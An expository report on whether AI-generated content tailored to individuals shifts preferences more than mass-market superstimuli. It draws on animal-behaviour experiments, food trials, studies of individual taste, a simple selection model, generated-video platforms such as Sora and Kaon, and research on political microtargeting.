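# Personalized Generated Content and Mass-Market Superstimuli: Which Changes Preferences More?

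## What superstimuli are and what tailoring to one person could add

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial object that triggers a stronger response than the natural things an animal evolved or learned to respond to. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and especially from the Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. He offered birds, fish and insects dummies that exaggerated one or two features of the real thing. Some birds preferred sitting on big, brightly coloured plaster eggs to sitting on their own. In 1950 he and A. C. Perdeck tested what makes a herring gull chick beg for food, which it does by pecking at the red spot near the tip of its parent's bill. A thin red rod with white bands near the end drew more pecks than a lifelike model of the parent's head.

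The chick seems to respond to a few features, such as redness and contrast, and its response keeps getting stronger as these features increase beyond what any real gull has. This does the chick no harm in the wild, because no parent has a bill like Tinbergen's rod.

Tinbergen had to guess which features to exaggerate and then test them. Sellers do much the same, and they don't need a theory. A firm releases a dozen snacks, songs or games and keeps the ones that sell. Competitors copy those with small changes, and some of the copies sell even better. After enough rounds, the products are very different from anything in nature, and the people who make them may not know why they sell. A mass-market superstimulus is one that sellers offer in the same form to everyone and keep because it sold or held attention. Sales also depend on price, shelf life and convenience, so a bestseller need not be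 unusually appealing. The analogy between gull chicks and shoppers, which the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued for in a 2010 book, also needs its own evidence.

### How strong an untailored stimulus can be

For food, some of that evidence comes from *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). The researchers admitted 20 adults of stable weight to a research ward of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on each of two diets, in random order. One diet contained no ultra-processed food, and the other got over 80% of its calories from it. Ultra-processed food is made industrially from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. The researchers matched the meals for calories offered, sugar, salt, fibre and the balance of carbohydrate, fat and protein. They served about twice what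 each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, an increase of about a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed one. The kitchen adjusted the quantity of food for each person, but it didn't tailor the recipes, and all 20 people got the same seven-day menu.

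Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and equally familiar, so their ratings don't support the idea that they ate more of the ultra-processed food because it tasted better. They did eat the ultra-processed meals faster. The solid food in those meals also had about 85% more energy per gram, because the researchers had matched the diets' energy density partly by adding drinks with dissolved fibre. Protein also made up slightly less of the ultra-processed diet. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference in intake, if people keep eating until they reach a fixed amount of protein. The trial therefore shows a large effect on behaviour but, unlike Tinbergen's experiments with rods, doesn't isolate the feature that produced it. It also shows that people can consume much more of something without saying that they like it more.

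Later trials suggest that 500 kilocalories is a high figure. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 adults in England started a trial of two eight-week diets, both of which followed national dietary advice. People lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. In a trial by Preston and colleagues, covered in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026), 43 men living at home showed no significant difference in energy intake between the diets, though the researchers had no objective check on what the men ate. Feeding trials of this kind have enrolled between about 10 and 55 people and lasted eight weeks at most, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026). Hall's figure is best read as the effect of a fairly extreme menu on 20 people in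 a closed ward.

### Engagement, persuasion and preference shift

The ward trial measured what people ate while the food was in front of them. For media, the counterpart is engagement, meaning countable use such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent or return visits. Engagement is easy to measure because platforms already log it. A researcher can find out how much tailoring adds to engagement by randomly assigning people to tailored or untailored content and comparing the logs.

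Persuasion is a change in a stated opinion or a decision after a message or a conversation. Logs don't show it, so researchers have to ask the same question of people who received the tailored message, people who received an untailored one and, preferably, people who received nothing. Asking again some weeks later shows whether the change lasted.

Preference shift is a change in what a person chooses or wants that lasts after the content that caused it is gone. Measuring it requires the most demanding study design. The researcher gives one group tailored content and another group untailored content for a while, takes both away, and then offers everyone the same choice among untailored options. Without that last step, the result is ambiguous. Suppose a feed picks up a woman's interest in sailing, and she starts watching videos for two hours a day instead of one. She may want the same things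 as before and be getting more of them, or the feed may have turned a mild interest into a strong one. Her viewing time is the same in both cases, so the researcher can distinguish them only by seeing what she chooses once the feed is gone. A person's preferences can also change without any increase in viewing time.

Hall and colleagues found that the order of the diets had no detectable effect on the gap in intake between them, so there is no sign that two weeks of ultra-processed food changed how much people ate in the next two. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day. But with only 20 participants, the study may have missed a carry-over effect. Participants could also choose only how much to eat from the current menu. The researchers never offered them a free choice between the two kinds of food, which a test of preference shift would need.

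### Personalization, generation, search breadth and feedback

A chatbot or a feed of AI-made videos can combine four things that are easily confused. Personalization is using information about a person to choose or make content for them. Generation is using an AI model to make text, images, audio or video, rather than picking items from an existing catalogue. Search breadth is the number of candidates a person or program considers before showing one. Feedback is using reactions to content to determine what comes next.

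Personalization, AI generation, and search guided by feedback can each occur without the others. A chart-topping single has come through a wide search with plenty of feedback from buyers, but it is the same for everybody. A fundraising letter that mentions the reader's street is personalized, but involves no search or AI. An advertisement that a model wrote and a company broadcasts to a whole country is generated, but neither personalized nor refined through search and feedback. A seller can use feedback from the whole crowd to learn what sells, or feedback from one customer to learn what that customer likes. These two kinds of feedback matter differently here.

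*Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023) comes close to isolating two of the four, personalization and generation. Participants answered a 20-item questionnaire about their memories, identity and interests, and the researchers used the answers to make 20 images for each person. For one participant, who described a memorable journey that began in Helsinki, they had a neural network repaint a photograph of a Helsinki landmark in the style of an existing artwork. Each participant rated their own images and 20 made for a partner in the same styles. The 40 people in the final analysis rated their own images as more appealing than their partner's, and about as appealing as paintings by human artists. The researchers did not search through thousands of candidates for the one with the greatest predicted appeal, or adjust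 the images after seeing a participant react. A short questionnaire can evidently capture some of what is particular to one person's taste. But participants only rated the images on a slider, so the experiment measured liking and did not test for lasting changes in preference.

### A simple model of shared and private appeal

The model below illustrates how much tailoring could add to a superstimulus that already works on most people. Its numbers don't describe any actual market.

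Suppose an item's pull on a viewer is the sum of its shared appeal, which is the same for the whole audience, and its private appeal, which is specific to that viewer. The two are independent and normally distributed across items, with a standard deviation of 1 for shared appeal and *s* for private appeal. The average item has a pull of zero.

A broadcaster looks at *N* items and shows everyone the one with the most shared appeal. Private appeal cancels out across the audience, so the average pull is E(*N*), the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. A personalizer who knows every viewer's taste instead picks, for each viewer, the item with the largest total. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), and the expected pull of the best item is

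E(*N*) × √(1 + *s*²).

With 1,000 items, E(*N*) is about 3.24. If tastes differ only a little (*s* = 0.3), personalization raises the pull to 3.38, a gain of 4%. If private appeal varies as much as shared appeal (*s* = 1), the pull rises to 4.58, a gain of 41%.

Real systems can predict private appeal only imperfectly. If the predictions correlate with the truth at *r*, a system can select only on the predictable part, which has a standard deviation of *r* × *s*, and the rest averages to zero. The multiplier shrinks to √(1 + *r*²*s*²). With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the gain falls to 4%, the same as with perfect predictions of weaker individual tastes (*s* = 0.3).

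| What the viewer gets | Expected pull | Gain over the best of 1,000 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 for everyone | 3.24 | – |
| Best of 1,000 for each viewer, *s* = 0.3 | 3.38 | 4% |
| Best of 1,000 for each viewer, *s* = 1, predictions correlate 0.3 | 3.38 | 4% |
| Best of 1,000 for each viewer, *s* = 1, perfect prediction | 4.58 | 41% |
| Best of 1,000,000 for everyone | 4.86 | 50% |
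| Best of 1,000,000 for each viewer, *s* = 1, perfect prediction | 6.88 | 112% |

In the table, broadcasting the best of a million items beats every way of personalizing a thousand. A broadcaster could also match the gains from tailoring by searching more items. Matching the 4% gain would require searching roughly 1,650 items instead of 1,000. Matching the 41% gain would require about 250,000, and the world's musicians do record that many songs.

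This comparison favors the broadcaster, which has a thousand times as many candidates. At any given *N*, tailoring multiplies the gain from searching, and the last row of the table combines the two. In practice, the two sides also differ in what they can learn. Pooling everyone's purchases shows which items have shared appeal, but private appeal has to be learned from one person's reactions, or from those of people who resemble her, so *r* may stay low however large the catalogue is. Measurements at Netflix, discussed later, give some evidence of how large the gain is in practice.

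The four ingredients enter the formula separately. Breadth is *N*, personalization makes private appeal a factor in the choice, feedback from the individual raises *r*, and generation changes where the items come from.

### How much of taste is private

Psychologists have measured something close to *s*. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) points out a mistake in research on attractive faces. Researchers had repeatedly cited a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that people agree about beauty. But alpha measures how reliable the average rating is, and with enough raters it is high even when individuals barely agree. If 80 judges correlate with one another at only 0.10, alpha is 0.90. People can make the same mistake with sales charts, because the ranking of hits can be stable even when individual tastes differ widely.

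He addressed this by having every judge rate every face twice, a week apart, so that lasting disagreements, which reflect private taste, could be separated from noise. In three experiments, private taste accounted for 49%, 56% and 44% of the stable variation. These figures exclude differences in how generously people rate everything, which don't matter in the model because a viewer who scores every item two points lower still has the same favourite. The three results correspond to values of *s* between about 0.9 and 1.1. With perfect prediction, choosing from 1,000 faces for each viewer would therefore add between a third and a half to the pull of the broadcast choice.

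A twin study by Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) found a similar split. In it, 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rated 200 faces. According to Medical News Today, two randomly chosen participants agreed by 48% on average, after an adjustment for inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

Taste in abstract art is more private than taste in faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to ratings of 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces by 95 women. Among the women who rated by their own taste, private taste made up 74% of the stable variation for the artworks and 36% for the faces, which makes *s* about 1.7 and 0.8. At 1.7, perfect personalization would roughly double the pull of the best of 1,000 artworks. But predictions of a person's private taste would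 have to correlate at about 0.65 with their actual private taste before choosing for them from 1,000 abstract paintings matched showing everyone the best of a million.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found the same ordering over a wider range, with more agreement about faces and landscapes than about architecture and artworks. One explanation, from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), is that the features of buildings and paintings have no clear relevance to most people's lives, so there is no reason for their tastes to converge. Tastes in voices seem to vary as tastes in paintings do. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), listeners heard trained singers perform lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and differed widely over which voices they liked.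 If this pattern holds for commercial media, tailoring can add the most to cultural content and the least to content that relies on responses nearly everyone has.

The value of *s* also depends on which items are compared. When Hönekopp kept only the faces of middling average attractiveness, the private share rose to 84%, and when he kept only the extremes, it fell to 35%. The share moved mainly because the faces differed less in shared appeal in the first set and more in the second, while the size of private taste hardly changed. Items in a catalogue that a market has already cut down to proven hits probably also differ little in shared appeal, which leaves mostly private taste to choose on. Personalization can therefore look very powerful inside such a catalogue, even though much of the items' appeal comes from the earlier, untailored selection.

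These studies asked people how attractive or likeable a picture or a voice was. None measured viewing time, let alone lasting wants, and Hall's participants showed that liking and consumption can differ. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much individuals differ in what they like, but only a rough guide to how much they differ in what they are drawn to consume.

### Where the assumptions give way

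The normal distribution has thin tails, so very extreme items are very rare. If shared appeal has a fatter tail, with an occasional song or game far beyond the rest, a wide search for mass-market content works better than the table indicates. A fatter tail in private appeal would favour tailoring. That may well be more realistic for some content, because a picture of one's own childhood street could matter enormously to one person and not at all to anyone else.

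In the model, the broadcaster and the personalizer also choose from the same pool of items. Generation breaks this assumption. The Helsinki painting did not exist before a participant filled in a questionnaire, and no broadcaster would have commissioned it. A generator can also make items for one viewer that would never recover their cost in a mass market, which is the basis for the claim that generation lifts the limits of selection. But generated items could just as well be worse on average. If generated videos have less shared appeal than the best human work, the private part of their appeal has to make up the difference before the viewer notices any gain.

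The model also assumes that tastes are fixed, which the twin study puts in doubt. Germine and colleagues traced individual differences in face preference mostly to experiences unique to each person, and Germine suggested in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these may include social and popular media. A later twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024), likewise found only small genetic effects on which faces, scenes and abstract images people prefer. If experience shapes private taste, content could help shape it too, and a preference shift would change a quantity the model holds constant. A hit that everybody hears might make tastes more alike and reduce *s*, while years of tailored content might make them more different and increase it. Twin studies can't show which of these happens, or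 how fast, because they divide the causes of taste into genes, family and individual experience without observing the effect of any particular experience.

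## Generated video feeds: the argument and the record since 2025

In 2025, soon after Google released its video generator Veo 3, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that generated video could hold people's attention far better than any existing platform. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reproduces his post at length in its essay *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*.

Karpathy starts from how a platform like TikTok works now. People make videos, at some expense, and try to work out from past views what audiences like. A ranking algorithm then decides which of the existing videos to show to whom. He called this system a "very, very poor optimizer", although he granted that people already find TikTok addictive. The algorithm can't show a viewer the video that would hold her longest if nobody has made it.

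The neural networks that generate video are differentiable, which means one can calculate how a small change to any number inside the network would change the picture. So a company could choose something measurable, such as viewing time, ad clicks or even the widening of viewers' pupils, and adjust the network directly to get more of it. Karpathy thought that adjusting only the prompts might already be strong enough.

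This argument does not require personalization, because a company could use the same methods to make one video that grips everybody or a different one for each viewer.

Karpathy may also have underrated the existing system. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on viewing records for about 118 million videos from a single year in one channel of one Chinese platform. That is a very broad search, even if each participant is guessing, and the returns to more breadth diminish quickly if appeal is normally distributed. But a gradient indicates which way to change a given video, which adding more candidates does not do. With a gradient, Tinbergen would have known the best direction to change every feature of his rod at once.

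### What a gradient through a video generator needs

Write the generator as a function *x* = *G*(*θ*, *p*, *z*), where *θ* stands for the network's weights, *p* for the prompt, *z* for the random noise it starts from and *x* for the finished video. Let *R*(*x*) be the time a viewer spends on the video. To raise *R* by changing the weights, the company needs the derivative of *R* with respect to *θ*, and the chain rule splits it into two factors:

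∂*R*/∂*θ* = ∂*R*/∂*x* × ∂*x*/∂*θ*.

The second factor is how the pixels change when the weights change. Anyone who has the generator's weights can compute this, but it takes a lot of computation. Current generators typically start from noise and remove it from the whole clip in repeated passes, as members of OpenAI's video team explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. One open model, MiniMax H3, runs its main network 49 times for each clip, and a faster version runs it four times, according to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running AI models. Computing an exact gradient requires working backward through all of those passes and through the decoder that turns the network's internal representation into pixels.

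The first factor, which is the harder one, is how much longer the viewer would have stayed if a given pixel had been slightly brighter, for every pixel in every frame. Viewers don't provide this information. If a viewer swipes away after eleven seconds, the log records how long she watched that video, but not how long she would have watched a slightly different one.

The usual way around this is a reward model, a second network that a company trains on logged videos and viewing times to predict how long a video will be watched. The prediction has a derivative with respect to the pixels, so the company can substitute it for *R* and compute the gradient. The generator then learns to increase predicted viewing time, which matches real viewing time only as far as the predictions are accurate.

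Reinforcement learning can make generated videos more appealing without a reward model. The company generates random variations, shows them to people, and adjusts the weights to make the better-received variations more likely. Averaged over enough reactions, these adjustments point in the direction of the true gradient, but they are very noisy. If videos can vary in 10,000 independent ways, a small random change typically affects appeal about a hundredth (1/√10,000) as much as a change of the same size in the best direction, and half the time it lowers appeal.

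In April 2026, Karpathy himself attributed part of AI's rapid progress in programming to explicit rewards, such as whether a test passes, and said that writing is much harder to judge (quoted in Willison, 2026). Viewing time is as explicit as a test result, but each measurement requires a person to spend time watching, whereas a computer can run a test thousands of times an hour on its own.

### Searching over prompts

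Prompt search changes the prompts given to a video generator and leaves its weights alone. A language model writes fifty prompts, the generator makes a video from each, and viewers or a reward model score the results. The language model then receives the best prompts with their scores and writes fifty variations on them. This doesn't require gradients of the generator, so a company can do it with a generator it rents. Snack makers test recipes in a similar way, but a round of prompt search can take only minutes.

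The method can find only videos that the generator can already make and that a prompt can produce. Prompts also give only coarse control. They can specify faster cuts or a sadder dog, but not the brightness of each frame.

Prompt search costs much more per person when the audience is small. The company fal, which rents out video models, charges $0.04 a second for the faster version of its model H3 Max at medium resolution, so a 15-second clip costs $0.60. Generating 1,000 candidates and keeping the best one costs $600. That is 0.06 cents per viewer for a broadcaster with a million viewers, but the full $600 for a service that runs the same search for one viewer. A reward model that rejected weak prompts before any video was generated would lower the cost for both, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

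### Little data, wrong predictions and boredom

Someone who watches 20-second videos for three hours a day reacts to 540 of them. That is plenty of data to learn that she likes sailing, but far too little to train a large network. In practice, a company would train one reward model on all its viewers and add a short list of numbers describing each one. This model would still predict shared tastes better than individual ones, so direct optimization would probably work earlier and better on what everyone responds to. If Karpathy is right about how powerful direct optimization is, it would first produce stronger mass-market superstimuli and only later tailor them to each viewer.

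However much data the reward model is trained on, that data covers only the kinds of video that already exist. Optimization favours the videos the model scores highest, including those it overrates. Suppose the model's prediction is a video's true appeal plus an independent error with the same variance. If a company picks the video with the highest prediction, on average only half of its predicted advantage over the average video is real.

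Gradients can make this worse because they can be used to create videos that the reward model misjudges, in addition to those found by chance. Researchers have known for more than a decade that imperceptible changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it with high confidence. Similarly, a generator might add a texture or flicker that raises predicted viewing time without making people watch longer. The two standard remedies are to penalize the generator for straying far from its original output and to retrain the reward model on people's reactions to the new videos. The penalty limits how extreme the videos can become. Retraining works, but its speed depends on how quickly people watch the new videos. A big platform can collect a million reactions to a new style within hours, far more than one viewer could provide.

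Viewing time also depends on what the viewer has just seen. Even the most gripping video is less gripping the second time, so if a system finds it and keeps making slight variants, she may stop watching. The reward model therefore has to account for her recent history and predict her viewing over weeks, but she provides only a handful of such long-run outcomes a year. A catalogue filled by millions of people is varied without the company having to plan for it, whereas tuning a generator towards one score tends to narrow what it produces. A company can reward variety explicitly, but then it has to know how much and what kind each person wants.

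Karpathy's optimizer is still possible, but the size of its effect has to be measured. The Algorithmic Bridge forecasts that generated video could become 10 or 100 times as addictive as TikTok and take up 12 hours of a teenager's day instead of 3, but it gives no measurements to support this.

### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025. Users could describe a scene to get a short video of it, put themselves in the video and post it to a feed. Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to TechCrunch figures in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026, and the app and website stopped working on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for outside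 developers' access.

Sora generated videos from users' prompts and did not tailor them to the person watching. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes how the company then ranked these posts for each viewer, using her likes, comments and followed accounts, other people's reactions and, unless she turned this off, her ChatGPT history. Sora replaced the camera with a generator but otherwise kept the arrangement that Karpathy had called a poor optimizer, in which people guess what others would like and an algorithm sorts a finite stock of videos.

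OpenAI also said it designed the ranking to favour making things over passive scrolling, and might remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait. If the company kept to that, Sora wasn't designed to maximize viewing time, so its decline reveals little about how well a feed designed to do so would perform. Downloads are also a poor guide because they count new users without measuring how long existing users stayed.

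At Sora's launch, OpenAI set an unusual standard of success, which Messina quoted on Product Hunt. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used Sora, and OpenAI would close the service if it couldn't achieve that. A survey asking users this would have been a better measure of what people want than any count of views. OpenAI gave different reasons for closing Sora. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and a need to focus, and said that the research team would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics.

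Sora's cameo feature, which puts a user into a video, does offer some evidence about private appeal. When the team tested it on its own staff, the internal feed consisted entirely of cameos within days, according to the account Sequoia Capital published. A clip of a colleague on the moon means a lot to people who know him but very little to anyone else. The system doesn't need hundreds of swipes to infer whom a user cares about, because she uploads her own face and picks her friends. The appeal of cameos fits the finding by Vessel and colleagues that people prefer images built from their own memories and interests. Another possible explanation is that most of the fun was in making the clips. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* includes the view that Sora was "less about consumption and more about creation". If so, an argument about optimizing what people watch doesn't account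 for much of what drew them to Sora.

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos inside its Meta AI app, about a week before Sora appeared. According to Fortune (2025), both services chose new videos for each person based on what that person had already engaged with. Like Sora, Vibes was a feed of videos made once and then ranked.

### Generated and human-made videos in the same feed

Shi and colleagues could compare how well the two kinds of video hold attention because the platform they studied shows both. They don't name the platform, but it is evidently Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users that employs four of the researchers. Their data cover its Local Life channel from June 2024 to May 2025. About 35% of active creators there had adopted the platform's own AI video tool, and its output made up about 30% of the channel's videos. Creators made these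 videos for general release, and the platform chose whom to show them to.

The researchers began with a sample of 24 million occasions on which the main feed had shown someone a video. Half the videos were AI-made. The human-made videos came from creators with much larger past audiences, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead paired occasions, one with each kind of video, that matched exactly on the viewer's sex, age band and city, the creator's city and category, the upload date and the time of day. They also required the closest available match on what the viewer had watched, and how the creator's videos had performed, over the previous 60 days. This left 47,288 pairs.

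Viewers reached the platform's threshold, which is seven seconds or the whole of a shorter video, less often for AI-made videos, by 7.6 percentage points. They also watched AI videos to the end 2.7 points less often. This second gap probably understates the difference, because shorter videos are easier to finish and the matching didn't account for length. The AI videos averaged 21 seconds and the human-made ones 41. Viewers also spent slightly less time on the AI videos, as would be expected with shorter videos.

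Shi and colleagues call this a weaker preference for AI videos. This report calls it lower engagement, and they did not test whether anyone's wants changed. The difference is modest, with whether a video was AI-made accounting for about 2% of the remaining variation in whether people got past the threshold. An outside detector flagged 24% of a sample of supposedly human-made videos as AI-generated. If it was right about some of them, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

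A more serious limit is that the matching kept mostly light users. Viewers in the final pairs had about 15 minutes of recorded viewing over the previous two weeks, compared with an average of 7 to 11 hours before matching. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about heavy viewers, the people a superstimulus would affect most. Its data also end in May 2025, the month Google released Veo 3, so they reflect an older generation of tools.

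Creators who used the AI tool made up for the lower engagement by uploading more videos. The researchers matched 2,497 creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 with similar creators who never did. Over the next two months, the adopters typically uploaded four more videos each, and the two groups' total views were about the same. Some of the adopters' views came from human-made videos they continued to upload, so the AI videos alone did not fully close the gap.

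The ranking algorithm limited the reach of AI videos. In matched pairs of videos, the AI video typically got 59 fewer showings in its first month, and each new AI video got even fewer on days after AI uploads had risen. The share of each video that people watched hardly changed as the supply of AI videos grew. Adding a very large number of candidates to the pool therefore did not make the feed more gripping, which bears on the effect of search breadth. The new videos may have been too similar to each other, or too weak on average, for the best of them to beat the existing videos.

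Shi and colleagues also compared two versions of the algorithm, one using the whole population's reactions and the other using each viewer's own. The share of AI videos shown to matched viewers was about two percentage points higher under the individual version. Perhaps a minority likes AI videos and only individual feedback can identify that minority, which would be a small case of private appeal. But an algorithm that learns from one person at a time may also be slower to detect that a video is dull.

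### The endless streams of August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nobody could generate decent video as fast as a viewer watched it. Then fal retrained the open model MiniMax H3 into H3 Max, which it says generates five seconds of video in under three seconds. fal also says H3 Max came first in its own human preference tests. Such tests pool ratings from many people, so a model scores well by making videos that appeal to many of them.

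On August 29 fal began a nonstop live stream on X that viewers could redirect by typing a prompt into the chat. *When the Audience Writes the Script* (2026), a blog analysis of the launch, notes that only short clips could be generated faster than they played, since a 15-second clip took about 16 seconds to make. According to Latent Space's *Fal’s H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026), Twitch and YouTube removed fal immediately, and the company set up its own site. There a language model wrote the prompts, viewers voted for the ones they liked, and a continuous version of the generator used up to two minutes of earlier video as context. Latent Space called the content "pure slop".

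*Infinite Slop*, by levelsio, presents a sister project as an endless AI television channel. Viewers can submit prompts, tap the screen to like what is on, and win karma and cash prizes for popular videos. An amateur version called SlopTV, which Latent Space also covered, used two consumer graphics cards to turn YouTube chat comments into clips, producing one 15-second clip about every 45 seconds.

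All of these channels make each video once, on the spot, and show it to the whole audience. The proposals and votes in fal's second version are half of what prompt search needs. The other half would be to give the winning prompts back to the language model as the starting point for the next batch. Even then, the search would be for shared appeal, because the votes would reflect the crowd's taste.

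Generated television also exists without any live control. Fairground AI Creator TV, which reached The Roku Channel in August 2026, shows AI-made video around the clock, according to PYMNTS's *AI Just Got Its First 24/7 TV Channel*. Every set receives the same broadcast, and human creators still help make the programmes, according to Engadget's *Your Roku TV offers AI slop for free*.

Cost is a major reason these channels are shared. At fal's list prices, an hour of continuous video costs $90 in the cheapest setting and $288 for the standard model at medium resolution. *When the Audience Writes the Script* assumes that a live channel earns a gross profit of $0.10 per viewer per hour. At that rate, a channel that costs $144 to $288 an hour needs roughly 1,400 to 2,900 simultaneous viewers to break even. A stream for one person would break even only if the price fell to about 1/900 of fal's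 lowest. A company with its own hardware pays less than list price, but it needs a lot of hardware. vLLM used eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips to make ten seconds of video in just under nine seconds.

The blog suggests two compromises. A service could split its audience into groups and generate one stream for each, or it could generate clips for individuals only when a sale is likely, for instance when a shopper asks how a jacket would fit. The second compromise would put tailored video into advertising and shopping well before it reached entertainment.

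### Plans to generate for each viewer

Some companies say they already generate content for individuals. The best funded of those covered here is Kaon AI, a Californian start-up that raised $60 million in 2026. Its chief executive, Jay Dang, told the trade outlet PYMNTS that a recommendation algorithm can't help a user if nobody ever made the perfect piece of content for her (*AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One*, 2026), which is almost the same argument as Karpathy's. PYMNTS's *Kaon Uses AI to Build a Different Video Story for Every Viewer* reports that Kaon generates a separate story world for each user every time she opens the app and pays for this with advertising. In its funding announcement, Kaon called its users a "live scientific sandbox" for new models. By its own account, the company has generation, personalization and a large supply of reactions to learn from.

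Kaon AI's app Emochi has more than two million daily users, who spend an average of 150 minutes a day on it, according to GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment*. These appear to be the company's own figures. If they are right, people who use Emochi spend about as long on it as TikTok users spend on TikTok. But the figures don't show how much of that time is due to tailoring, because no comparable group used the same app with stories written for everyone.

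Users also can't be watching two and a half hours of continuous generated video a day. GamesBeat puts Kaon's annual revenue at $45 million. Two million people at 150 minutes a day make about 1.8 billion hours a year, so the company takes in roughly 2.5 cents per hour of use, while the cheapest video from fal costs $90 per hour. Even if Kaon's own infrastructure were a hundred times cheaper to run, most of those minutes would have to be something other than newly generated video.

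Giant, a start-up that makes stories for children, says it offers episodes in which the child is a character and the other characters remember her (GamesBeat, *Giant raises $8M to build interactive storytelling for kids*). In the game Fortnite, developers can now add characters that improvise their replies to each player. In both cases, much of the tailoring responds to what the child or player openly does, which the system can observe without a reward model.

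Spotify has described a more gradual path. PYMNTS reported that at its 2026 investor day, the company presented a Large Taste Model, which it is training on 3.4 trillion listening signals a day and intends to use to generate audio and remixes for individual listeners. This was still a plan in May 2026. Audio takes much less computing than video, and a remix also has the advantage of starting from a song that has already proved popular with many people and changing only the details to suit one person. OpenAI's deal with Disney would have worked similarly, by letting people make their own videos with more than 200 well-known characters, but it ended along with Sora before any money was paid.

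## Political messages tailored to the reader

### Cambridge Analytica and the Facebook experiments

Microtargeting means sending people different messages based on their recorded traits. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, made the practice notorious. In September 2016, while the firm was working for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that it held four or five thousand data points on every adult in the United States and could predict their personalities. He said a campaign could use these "psychographic" profiles to promote gun ownership, showing an anxious voter a picture of a burglar and a traditional voter a picture of a father and son hunting.

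Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, finished investigating the firm in October 2020. She concluded that it had mostly used well-known methods, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and that some of its own staff had doubted those predictions. She did not measure whether the ads changed anyone's vote. Opinion on that was already split. Scientific American had contrasted insiders who vouched for psychographic messages with academics such as the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who thought the power of targeted online ads was widely exaggerated.

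The best-known evidence that personality targeting works comes from ads for cosmetics and phone games. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported three field experiments on Facebook, which together reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected users by the pages they had liked, such as pages popular with extraverts or introverts. They then showed both groups ads written for extraverts and ads written for introverts. Matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. But the beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to only 390 sales.

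Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook, not the researchers, had decided who within each group saw which ad. Facebook's delivery system is designed to show each ad to the people most likely to respond, so those who saw a matched ad may already have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Matz's team replied that this was very unlikely to explain the results, but only random assignment could rule it out. In two of the three experiments, the matched ad was also compared with an ad written for the opposite personality, and that mismatched ad might have put people off.

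### Comparing a targeted ad with the best ad for everyone

MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a comparison that Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023, which avoids both problems. In the first phase, over 23,000 people took an online survey about either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or a universal basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch one of many video ads or to read only basic information about the policy. They used the results to train a model that predicts which ad works best on which kind of person.

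In the second phase, they randomly assigned over 5,000 participants to one of four treatments: the ad the model picked for someone with their traits, the ad with the best overall results in the first phase, an ad chosen at random, or information only. The targeted ad and the best single ad both came from the same round of testing, so any difference between them is due to personalization.

A comparison with random ads can't by itself show that personalization works. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) trained a model to choose among five ads attacking Joe Biden and compared its choices with random ones. Among people with no party allegiance who hadn't yet voted, he found that targeting cut the share who intended to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points. But if one of the five ads was the best for nearly everybody, the model would have shown it to nearly everybody and beaten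 random choice without personalizing.

Tappin's team found that choosing an ad by one trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. The gain differed widely between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting was "clearly not mind control", though it was often a good idea.

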